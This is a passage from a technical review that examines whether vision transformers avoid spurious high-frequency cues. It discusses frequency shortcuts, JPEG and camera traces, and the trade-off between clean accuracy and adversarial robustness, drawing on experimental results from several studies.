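Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, compared all 144 attention heads of a ViT-Base/16 pre-trained on ordinary photographs, using chest X-rays that often have text such as a hospital label in the corner. On one X-ray, the tenth head of the eighth layer put 34.6 per cent of its attention on a single patch containing text. In 123 of 200 X-rays, this head attended more than twice as strongly to the top-left corner as to the lungs.

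To test whether the text was responsible, they painted over the corner with realistic tissue texture. The head's attention to the lungs then rose by 52 per cent on average in the 123 affected images and hardly changed in the others. They found similar heads in DeiT-Base and ViT-Large/16, and the original head behaved the same way on a second collection of X-rays. Fine-tuning all layers on 200 X-rays barely changed the share of affected images, which went from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent.

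None of this shows that the text influences a diagnosis. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi disabled the head in a ViT trained to classify X-rays, predictions changed for 4.9 per cent of the affected images and 5.2 per cent of the others. Disabling three heads changed 9.8 and 11.7 per cent, respectively. They argue that other parts of the network carry the same information, so the model can do without these heads. The results are equally consistent with a classifier that ignores the text, because a head can attend to a high-contrast patch without later layers using its output.

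Editing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would distinguish these explanations.

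## High-frequency patterns as spurious cues

Shao and colleagues' third premise is that fine patterns act as spurious cues, which correlate with the labels but carry little meaning. The water behind a bird and the hospital label on an X-ray are cues of the same kind, but people can see those, while they may overlook fine patterns. Later experiments confirm the premise for some fine patterns, mainly the traces that image processing leaves in a picture, but not for high-frequency content in general.

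### Four properties that can come apart

The premise combines four claims about a pattern: it is high-frequency, people cannot see it, a small attack can alter it, and its link to the label is spurious. A pattern can have some of these properties without the others.

Suppose narrow bars in a bird's plumage identify its species, and their pixels alternate between 110 and 130 grey levels. The bars are a high-frequency pattern, but a person can see them and they are a valid cue. An attack with a radius of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, could not erase them, because the pixels would still alternate between about 112.5 and 127.5. Suppose also that a camera lens darkens the corners of every photograph by two grey levels. This pattern is low in frequency, but hardly anyone would notice it, and the same attack could remove it. If most pictures of one species came from that camera, the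 pattern would also be a spurious cue.

| Pattern | High in frequency | Hard to see | Easy to alter | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine bars in plumage | Yes | No | No | No |
| Water behind a waterbird | Mostly no | No | No | Yes |
| Slightly darker corners | No | Yes | Yes | If one class comes mostly from that camera |
| Traces of file compression | Mostly yes | Yes | Yes | If classes differ in compression |

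Showing that a pattern is spurious requires evidence that it predicts the label in the training data, that the model uses it, and that the model makes more errors when the correlation no longer holds. Shao and colleagues provided none of this evidence and based their inference on Wang, Wu and colleagues' work on CNNs, their own filtered attack and their pictures of first-block outputs. They hypothesized that ViTs learn fewer features with "high correlation with labels but less semantic meanings". Their examples, edges and lines, include object outlines, which are often the best evidence for a label.

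### Finding frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of image frequencies that a model uses as a spurious cue for a class. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) searched for such sets in models trained on ten ImageNet classes. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and recorded how much the model's error rose. The 5 per cent of frequencies whose removal raised the error most formed the "dominant frequency map" of that class.

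They then filtered all the test images, keeping only the frequencies in the map. The true positive rate is the share of filtered images from the class that the model still classifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of filtered images from other classes that the model wrongly assigns to the class. If both rates are high, these frequencies push the model towards that class whatever the image shows.

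For a ResNet-18, the zebra map gave a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 12 per cent. The container-ship map gave 54 and 19 per cent. When Wang and colleagues trained the same network on images with altered textures, the zebra shortcut disappeared, but a stronger one appeared for Siamese cats. The model recognised 98 per cent of the filtered cats and labelled 55 per cent of the other filtered images as Siamese cats. The researchers attributed this shortcut to shape.

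High frequencies have no special role in these results. In a further test, the researchers trained networks on artificial images in four classes, one of which used a single frequency band. The networks learned that class first whether its band was the lowest or the highest. They evidently relied on whatever separated the classes most easily.

Calling the zebra pattern spurious is also debatable, since stripes are a large part of what makes an animal a zebra. The ResNet-18 confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, which shows that it relied on the stripes without the animal. The other evidence is weaker. The researchers tested the model on 70 pictures of horses in various artistic styles and counted "zebra" as the correct label because horses have a similar shape. The model labelled two of them as zebras. But it had no class for horses, and there is little basis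 for expecting it to label an unstriped animal as a zebra.

### From a ResNet to a transformer

Wang and colleagues also trained a ViT-B on the ten classes and tested it on images filtered with the maps of the ResNet-18 trained on altered textures. The table gives the percentage true and false positive rates for five of the classes.

| Class | ResNet-18, true | ResNet-18, false | ViT-B, true | ViT-B, false |
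|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | 98 | 55 | 82 | 22 |
| Container ship | 6 | 6 | 92 | 25 |
| Golden retriever | 60 | 8 | 72 | 6 |
| Trailer truck | 10 | 1 | 60 | 3 |
| Zebra | 6 | 0.2 | 46 | 3 |

The researchers concluded that the ViT can exploit shortcuts that the ResNet learned. The figures for Siamese cats support this, but those for container ships don't, because the ResNet recognised only 6 per cent of ships from these frequencies. The ViT's tendency to answer "container ship" must have come from its own training.

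For trailer trucks, the ViT recognised 60 per cent of the filtered images with few false positives. That looks more like recognising an object from very little information than a bias towards one answer. The experiment therefore shows that a ViT can have frequency shortcuts, but provides only one clear case of transfer.

### Shortcuts across all of ImageNet

Removing frequencies one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. It would also have taken about 354 days for a ResNet-18 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) introduced a search that takes about nine days.

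The search divides the frequency grid into large squares, draws random sets of 60 per cent of them, and measures the model's error on images containing only those frequencies. It keeps the best sets for each class, cuts them into smaller squares and draws again. After six rounds, about 0.6⁶, or 5 per cent, of the frequencies remain. A class counts as having a shortcut if the model's true positive rate on images filtered to its remaining frequencies exceeds a chosen threshold. The table gives the number of such classes at three thresholds. CCT is a hybrid transformer that makes its tokens with convolutions.

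| Model | Above 10 per cent | Above 50 per cent | Above 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Both transformers have more shortcut classes than either ResNet, but this count ignores false positives, which the 2023 method used to distinguish bias from recognition. A model that still classifies well when frequencies are missing would also have a high count, so the table doesn't prove that transformers rely more on spurious cues. The random search can also miss shortcuts, especially strong ones.

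One class that passed the highest threshold, "window screen", does look like a case of bias. ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of the ordinary pictures of window screens but 94 per cent of the filtered ones. Keeping a few scattered frequencies may make many pictures look like a mesh.

### Where shortcuts help and where they hurt

Wang and colleagues compared classes with and without shortcuts on several test sets. Models did better on the shortcut classes when tested on newly collected ImageNet photographs, corrupted images, and images altered by FGSM, a single-step attack, with a limit of 4/255. They did worse on the shortcut classes on the renditions in ImageNet-R, and about the same on both groups on sketches.

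Most of these shortcuts correspond to textures. A new photograph of the same kind of object usually has the same texture, and blur or noise often leaves enough of it to recognise, but a cartoon or sketch replaces it. A pattern that is reliable for one set of images can therefore be misleading for another.

The losses on renditions are stronger evidence than the gains elsewhere. Models already did better on the shortcut classes in ordinary photographs, so doing better on them in corrupted images may only mean that these classes are easier. On renditions, models did worse on the shortcut classes than on the others, and the classes being easier cannot explain that.

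The attack results also suggest that spurious cues need not be fragile. CCT had the most shortcut classes and the best accuracy under attack, and the researchers argued that small perturbations hardly change textures. But FGSM is a weak attack, and the four models also differ in architecture and training. A test with AutoAttack would show whether the shortcut classes keep their advantage under a stronger attack.

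### Low-frequency shortcuts

Spurious cues can also be low-frequency, while fine detail holds the better evidence. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They used the DCT to remove the lowest frequencies from both training and test images, and trained new models on the filtered training images.

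A ResNet-50 was trained on photographs of ground surfaces with six optimiser settings. Removing only the lowest-frequency component, which holds the average level of each colour channel, raised average accuracy from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent. Across the texture tasks, removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10 points. The full images contained the same fine detail, so the models had evidently learned to rely on brightness and shading at the expense of that detail.

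Those test images came from the same source as the training images, so the gain does not show what happens when a correlation in the training data no longer holds. Şirin and colleagues tested this with NICO++, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in different surroundings. They trained a ResNet-50 on four kinds of surroundings and tested it on a different kind. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by 8 points in one such test and by 4 in another.

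Şirin and colleagues found the same bias towards low frequencies in two small ViTs. Removing the lowest frequencies helped these models on tissue and ground but not on fabrics, where the pictures show people wearing the clothes. On fabrics, the ViT kept relying on the lowest remaining frequencies, whereas a ResNet-50 shifted to finer detail after losing just one component. They attributed the difference to the ViT's separate patches but did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, relying less on fine detail can make a ViT more dependent on spurious cues.

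### Traces of cameras and image processing

An image file can also carry traces of how someone took or saved the picture. JPEG compression, for example, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of waves. It then rounds the waves' amplitudes, usually most coarsely at high frequencies. A quality setting controls the rounding, and a chroma subsampling setting determines whether the file stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. At high quality, people can rarely tell the compressed image from the original.

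Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 trained models retain such traces. They froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its features to identify how images had been processed. For models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could distinguish six JPEG settings with over 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent by guessing.

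For cameras, the researchers masked the central 95 per cent of each photograph so that the classifier could not guess the camera from the subject. With every caption-trained model, the classifier still named the correct manufacturer in more than 20 per cent of cases, and with some models in more than 30 per cent. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right in 11 per cent of cases.

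These traces affected which images the models treated as similar. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether each model could match a query picture to the other camera's picture of the same subject. When the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, one model's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85 per cent.

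How a model was trained mattered more than whether it was a transformer. Among the ten images that a large CLIP ViT ranked most similar to a photograph, 70.0 per cent came from the same type of camera as the photograph. The figure was 53.1 per cent for a ViT trained on ImageNet labels and 54.1 per cent for DINOv2, a ViT trained on images alone. ConvNeXt models trained on labels were generally more sensitive to processing than the label-trained ViTs. But the ConvNeXt inputs were 384 by 384 pixels and the ViT inputs were 224 by 224, so part of the difference may come from the extra detail.

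### Correlations in ImageNet and LAION

Ramos and colleagues showed that models detect these traces but did not show why. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the traces correlate with image content in the training data, so models learn them as spurious cues.

The association between ImageNet classes and JPEG settings, measured with Cramér's V (0 for unrelated labels, 1 for a perfect association), was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. With this many classes and images, the usual way of computing V would give about 0.03 and 0.04, respectively, by chance alone. The correlations are therefore real but weak, and part of the difference between the datasets comes from the larger number of classes in ImageNet-21k.

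ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models were all more sensitive to the traces when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k than when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. The two datasets also differ in size and content, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the correlation.

Researchers found correlations between camera data and caption topics in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of the images still had their camera data, and the researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for instance, tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

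### Strengthening the correlation

To test whether correlation causes sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues controlled the correlation between JPEG settings and ImageNet classes in the training data. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two kinds of chroma subsampling to get 22 JPEG labels, and randomly assigned one label to each class. They then recompressed every training image, using the label of its class with probability pᵢ and a random label otherwise.

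At pᵢ = 50 per cent, about 52 per cent of a class's images have its assigned label, because a random draw sometimes picks that label too. At 100 per cent, every image has its class's label, which narrows the possible classes to the roughly 45 out of 1,000 that share it.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As pᵢ rose, the JPEG setting became easier to predict from the model's features, and so did resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although only the compression had changed. The model apparently became more sensitive to low-level traces in general.

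Accuracy was measured by giving each test image the label most common among the training images with the most similar features. On ordinary test images, weak correlations between compression traces and labels in the training set made no noticeable difference, but strong ones clearly lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose on test images compressed according to the same rule as the training set. The compression trace was a spurious cue because it predicted the label in training, the model used it, and the model made more errors when the correlation was gone.

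The researchers measured how much the traces skew a model's predictions by comparing two extreme cases. In one, the images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image and all other images have a different one. In the other, this is reversed. The accuracy gap between the two cases also grew with pᵢ.

In the same experiment, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 also became more sensitive to the traces as the correlation grew. Stojnić and colleagues concluded that the effect does not depend on the architecture. They used different training recipes for the ViTs and the ResNet, so the experiment shows that ViTs learn these cues but is not a fair comparison of the two families.

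To test camera cues, researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million LAION images with weaker, natural and stronger correlations between topics and camera data. ResNet-50, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt models trained with CLIP's method on the stronger set were more affected by camera cues and less accurate at recognising content. However, some of these cues may be coarse and easy to see, such as the background blur produced by a wide aperture.

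It is less certain how much of ordinary models' sensitivity comes from correlations. The ResNet-50 trained with random JPEG labels retained less information about compression than one trained on the original ImageNet. The researchers took this as a sign that ImageNet's own correlations have an effect. But random recompression also exposes the model to many compression settings within every class, which could teach it to ignore them.

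Stojnić and colleagues also trained models on AI-generated images that all had the same JPEG settings. These models were about as sensitive to compression as models trained on ordinary ImageNet, although the settings could not predict anything. They suggested that the image generator had reproduced compression traces from its own training data. Another possibility is that any model that uses fine detail will respond somewhat to compression.

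### Blur, colour changes and later correction

Stojnić and colleagues tried to make models trained on the original ImageNet less sensitive to image processing and cameras. Adding blurred images to a ResNet-50's training greatly reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both. Since blur mainly removes fine detail, this suggests that processing traces lie largely in the high frequencies, while camera traces also extend to lower ones.

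The same remedy works for a transformer. Ramos and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 using CLIP's method, with and without such alterations, and found that the alterations greatly reduced the influence of image processing on the model's predictions.

Stojnić and colleagues added one linear layer after the features of already trained models. They alternated between training a classifier to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output and training the layer to make that classifier fail. They also trained the layer to keep each feature vector close to its original direction and to push apart images that shared a JPEG setting. Training only on JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. The method worked on label-trained ViTs, CLIP and DINOv2.

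The next table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The JPEG and manufacturer columns show how often a classifier could identify each from the features. Distraction is the gap in percentage points between the two extreme cases.

| Remedy | JPEG setting | Manufacturer | Accuracy | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
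| Blur and colour changes | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both remedies work, and they work better together, but they lower this model's accuracy by up to 1.7 points. Most of the other models that received the added layer kept the same accuracy or improved slightly. The natural effect is small in this network, since even the extreme arrangement of JPEG settings changed its accuracy by only 2.7 points (first row).

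Training with blur and colour changes also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5 to 37.7 per cent on renditions and from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent on sketches. These gains may not come from the model ignoring compression, because training on grey and recoloured images directly prepares it for sketches. The added layer is a better test, since its training varied only the JPEG settings. It often improved results on shifted data, especially for the models that had been most sensitive, but sometimes lowered them for DINOv2.

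### Which fine patterns are spurious

Compression is the best-established case. Resizing has similar support, because Stojnić and colleagues repeated their experiment with 13 image sizes in place of the JPEG labels and again found that sensitivity grew with the correlation. Textures are less clearly spurious, because although they can fail as cues in drawings, a zebra's stripes or a bird's plumage remain good evidence in photographs.

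Vision transformers also learned the compression cue when it was available, and a CLIP ViT was among the models most influenced by camera type. Training on altered images protects models from such cues more than their architecture does.

These findings still do not show that the patterns making CNNs easy to attack are the spurious ones, as Shao and colleagues' argument requires. Stojnić and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so it remains unknown whether a model that relies more on compression traces is also easier to fool with PGD. Most of the fine detail that an attack disturbs could belong to the object.

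## The trade-off between fitting fine patterns and generalising

A model that ignores the fine detail an attack disturbs should lose accuracy if much of that detail belongs to the object. Shao and colleagues' last premise is that learning fine patterns involves this kind of trade-off, helping on ordinary images but hurting under attack. The idea came from research on CNNs and simple mathematical models, and later experiments on ViTs show that it holds only under certain conditions.

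### Three kinds of accuracy

"Generalising" can mean classifying new images from the same source as the training set, which clean accuracy measures. It can also mean classifying shifted images, such as foggy photographs or sketches. Accuracy under attack is a separate aim, because an attacker picks the worst change to each image instead of a typical one.

Researchers have reported conflicts between every pair of these aims, most often between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and fitted a formula in which the change needed to make a model misclassify an image shrinks by a fixed amount each time the model's error rate halves. The proposed explanation is that responding strongly to the differences between dog breeds helps a model classify dogs, but also lets a smaller change to the image switch the prediction from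 one breed to another. This can happen even if the model doesn't rely on meaningless patterns.

Clean accuracy can conflict with accuracy on shifted images. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, accepted a four-point drop in average accuracy on bird pictures to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. Adversarial training can improve accuracy under attack but make a model worse at recognising objects in fog.

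### A task in which the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_(d+1) = η·y + random noise with variance 1

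With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature x₁ gives the right label 95 per cent of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51 per cent of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the average is 99.9 per cent accurate.

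If an attacker shifts all the weak features by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the mean of their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 and accuracy falls to 0.1 per cent. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. The table shows accuracy in per cent for several sizes of shift.

| Classifier | No attack | Shift of 0.01 | Shift of 0.03 | Shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
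| Average of the weak features | 99.9 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| Strong feature alone | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the attacker can shift features by at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy therefore has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

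The trade-off arises because the attack makes examples of one class look exactly like rare examples of the other. After the shift, the weak features of a +1 example look like those of an ordinary −1 example, but its strong feature still equals +1 in 95 per cent of cases. The same combination occurs without any attack in the 5 per cent of −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must assign the same label to both, so each percentage point of clean accuracy it loses can gain at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy.

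More training data would not resolve the conflict, because it lies in the task itself. But the conflict arises only if the strong feature is imperfect and the attacker can reverse the weak features. If p were 1, the strong feature would give perfect accuracy with or without the attack. For shifts below about 0.014, the average of the weak features is the better choice even under attack.

Several of the same researchers later described a similar task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). Ordinary training on this task finds an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. Low robust accuracy after ordinary training therefore doesn't prove that robustness has to reduce accuracy.

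The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training sets.

### High frequencies in convolutional networks

Shao and colleagues took their argument about low-pass copies from Wang and colleagues, who also ran an experiment that bears on whether the fine patterns CNNs learn act as the weak features. Wang's group trained a ResNet-18 on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on complete images. With the cutoff at a wavelength of about 2.7 pixels, both versions fitted 98 per cent of their training images. The low-frequency version classified 75.2 per cent of the test images correctly and the high-frequency version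 10.0 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes.

They concluded that low-frequency patterns generalise much better. However, the high-frequency version had not been trained on the broad light and shade that dominate a complete image, so this unfamiliar content may have caused many of its errors. Yin and colleagues avoided this mismatch by filtering both the training and the test images. They reached more than 50 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs with so few low frequencies that people could hardly see anything in them. Fine patterns therefore do generalise to new images when those images are filtered in the same way as the training images.

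Learning such patterns also differs from memorising the training set. When Wang and colleagues gave the training images random labels, the network could fit them only by memorising, and it learned almost nothing that helped it classify strongly blurred copies of the images. A network trained with the correct labels classified about 40 per cent of those copies correctly after one pass through the data. This network used broad patterns first and added fine ones later, while the memorising network did not follow that order.

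To test whether fine patterns cause fragility, the researchers smoothed the filters in a trained network's first layer by adding to each weight a constant times the sum of its eight neighbours. The table shows accuracy in per cent without smoothing and with the strongest smoothing. The PGD radius is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Smoothing | Clean | PGD, radius 0.03 | PGD, radius 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
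| Ordinary training | None | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary training | Strongest | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Adversarial training | None | 70.7 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Adversarial training | Strongest | 63.8 | 33.7 | 13.1 |

Smoothing improves robustness less than adversarial training does, and it lowers clean accuracy more. It reduces the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 22.5 points and raises its accuracy at the smaller radius by 8.3 points, while adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by 14.9 points and raises accuracy at that radius by 40. Smoothing the adversarially trained network lowers its accuracy at the radius used in training. Its robustness must therefore come from more than a weak response to high frequencies, and Wang and colleagues noted that smooth filters don't always make a network robust. They did not retrain the later layers after smoothing, so part of the lost clean accuracy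 may come from those layers receiving inputs they were not fitted to.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues gave a more general account of patterns that help with classification and fail under attack. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, the feature is useful if

average of y·f(x) > 0

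and robustly useful if

average of [ the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean inputs, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong label. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, each weak feature has an average of 0.03 for the positive class. A shift of 0.06 changes this to −0.03, the average for the negative class.

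Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with seemingly wrong labels to show that real images contain such features. For each training image, they chose another class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still plainly show a truck to a person, so only the perturbation connects it with its label.

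A new network trained on these pictures classified 63.3 per cent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original set. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so all trucks, for example, were given the same wrong label. Learning from the visible content would then lead the network to the wrong answer, yet it still classified 43.7 per cent of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10 per cent, so the fragile patterns must predict the real classes.

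This is strong evidence against treating fragile patterns as mere overfitting. But non-robust features are not defined by frequency. Yin and colleagues thought the nearly invisible high-frequency patterns in their experiment were likely related to those found by Ilyas and colleagues, whose relabelling experiment did not separate frequencies.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that a pattern can help with one training method and be useless for others. They built images that contained only robust or only non-robust features and used them to train networks in four ways, three of which need no labels. They compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained the same way on natural CIFAR-10 images. Across the four methods, networks trained on robust features kept at least 79 per cent of the natural accuracy, while those trained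 on non-robust features kept as little as 31 per cent.

Li and colleagues called the non-robust features shortcuts tied to a training method. They had extracted both the robust and non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so training with labels cannot explain the difference. The result suggests that non-robust features carry less information about what an image shows, but it doesn't contradict the finding that they predict labels on new images.

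Another objection is that some attacks don't use predictive features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call the weaknesses these attacks exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ran the altered images through four copies trained from different random starting weights. If the copies' predictions also moved towards the wrong class, the attack had probably changed a feature that all the networks had learned from the data, but if the predictions hardly moved, it had exploited a bug.

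The copies' answers hardly changed for 39.6 per cent of the successful attacks at a radius of three grey levels, but for only 0.2 per cent at eight, so weak attacks depend much more on bugs. Shao and colleagues' main comparison used radii of at most two and a half grey levels, so some of the differences they measured may have little to do with fine patterns in the data. But an attacker can combine more small changes in a larger image, so attacks on ImageNet may start to depend mainly on features at a smaller radius.

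Sharpness-aware minimisation, the method used to train the most robust ViT in Shao and colleagues' comparison, reduced the share of bugs at three grey levels from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent. The size of the change needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 3.3 grey levels, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13. If the same mechanism is at work in the ViT, the model became more robust by losing blind spots, without having to give up any predictive patterns.

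### Trading one frequency band for another

Yin and colleagues found that training CNNs with random pixel noise or adversarial examples made them more robust to noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect high frequencies. Both methods also made the networks less robust to fog and low contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. On the most severe contrast corruption, adversarial training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent.

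Their explanation was that these methods make a network depend less on high frequencies and more on low ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that removing high-frequency features this way lowers clean accuracy considerably.

This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment, which combines many kinds of image alteration, improved robustness to nearly every corruption they tested. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) mixed alterations from separate frequency bands and made a CIFAR-10 model less sensitive to added waves at all frequencies.

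Frequency also doesn't explain some results. Yin and colleagues trained a network on images containing random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less robust to fog itself. Under the heaviest fog, its accuracy was 46.3 per cent, against 74.3 per cent for an ordinary network. Fog and random noise can have the same spectrum but arrange light and shade differently, so robustness in a frequency band doesn't guarantee robustness to everything in that band.

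### Training ViTs to use high frequencies

The main counterexample for ViTs comes from a training method called HAT. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compared a ViT-B with two ResNets trained with the same augmentation. On unfiltered ImageNet photographs, the ViT was 82.0 per cent accurate, against 79.8 for ResNet-50 and 81.6 for ResNet-101. It also did better than both when a filter kept only low frequencies, but worse when the filter kept only high ones. Bai, Yuan and colleagues treated the lower accuracy on high frequencies as a weakness to correct, whereas Shao and colleagues had associated it with robustness.

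HAT adds adversarial perturbations to the training images. At each step, it minimises

error(x) + max over δ of [ 3 · error(x + δ) + 0.01 · (difference between the answers to x and x + δ) ]

where δ may change each pixel value by at most two grey levels. Bai and colleagues used this objective for 200 passes through the data, followed by 100 passes of ordinary training. In a preliminary test, they compared perturbations from different frequency bands.

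| Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0 |
| Low frequencies only | 81.9 |
| High frequencies only | 83.0 |
| All frequencies | 83.2 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the gain from high frequencies is too large for that. After this training, the ViT was also better at classifying images that contained only high frequencies. Ordinary training for 690 passes took about as much computing time but reached only 82.4 per cent accuracy, so extra computing time doesn't explain the gain.

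The version that used all frequencies also improved on shifted images. Its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 72.6 per cent on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the test set, and from 36.1 to 38.5 per cent on sketches. Its mean corruption error fell from 46.4 to 42.2. Nearly all the other transformers tested also improved on shifted images. Adversarial training helped most when data were scarce, as in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues. With an eighth of the training images, it raised the ViT's clean accuracy by 7.1 points.

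A model can rely more on a frequency band without becoming fragile in that band, because some fine patterns are stronger than others. If 100 features with a mean of 0.3 replace the 10,000 weak features in the earlier task, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, so classifying by their average is again right 99.9 per cent of the time. An attack that shifts each feature by 0.06 lowers the mean only to 0.24, and accuracy stays at 99.2 per cent. The calculation is the same whether the features are high or low in frequency. Training with high-frequency perturbations could therefore teach a ViT to rely on fine patterns that are strong enough to survive them.

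Bai and colleagues did not report accuracy under PGD or AutoAttack, so their results show gains only in clean accuracy and on shifted images. Their closest test added waves to images, one frequency at a time. The ordinary ViT was highly sensitive to high-frequency waves, and the HAT version was less sensitive, especially at high frequencies. HAT therefore improved both the model's use of high-frequency content and its resistance to high-frequency noise. An adversarial attack could still do much more harm than a fixed wave, and the final 100 passes of ordinary training may have let the model relearn fragile patterns.

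Distillation provides some of the missing evidence. Bai and colleagues found that training a ViT-B to imitate a CNN raised its clean accuracy from 82.0 to 83.6 per cent, mainly because it used high frequencies better. In Shao and colleagues' tests, essentially the same method doubled a DeiT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack. This evidence is indirect because the two studies tested separately trained models, but it is hard to reconcile with a general rule that better use of fine detail makes ViTs easier to fool.

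### Showing low frequencies first

The order in which a model sees frequencies can also change what it relies on. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ViTs with the label-free DINOv2 method. For the first three-quarters of training, they halved the images' width and height, which removes fine detail. They then used full-sized images, covering part of each with random noise.

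Small ViTs were trained on 100 ImageNet classes with one or both parts of the method, and their accuracy, in per cent, was measured with a linear classifier on the frozen features. The table omits the noise-only model because it was trained for fewer passes over the data than the standard model.

| Training | Clean | Low contrast | Gaussian noise | Average over 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
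| Standard DINOv2 | 78.6 | 51.5 | 32.1 | 46.8 |
| Small images first | 78.4 | 55.2 | 29.6 | 46.6 |
| Small images first, then noise patches | 78.4 | 56.1 | 57.5 | 52.9 |

Starting training with small images made the model more robust to low contrast but less robust to noise. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the model relied more on high frequencies, even though it had seen fewer of them. Adding the noise patches more than made up for the lost robustness to noise, so the complete method improved robustness at both low and high frequencies while barely reducing accuracy on clean images.

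About 85 per cent of the average gain, however, came from the four noise corruptions, which resemble the patches used in training. With a ViT-B and all 1,000 classes, the gain disappeared. Clean accuracy fell from 77.8 to 76.2 per cent, and the error on corrupted images hardly changed, going from 56.5 to 56.7 per cent. The only remaining benefit was that training was 1.6 times faster. The researchers ran no adversarial attacks, so their results are evidence only about corrupted images.

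### The price of adversarial training

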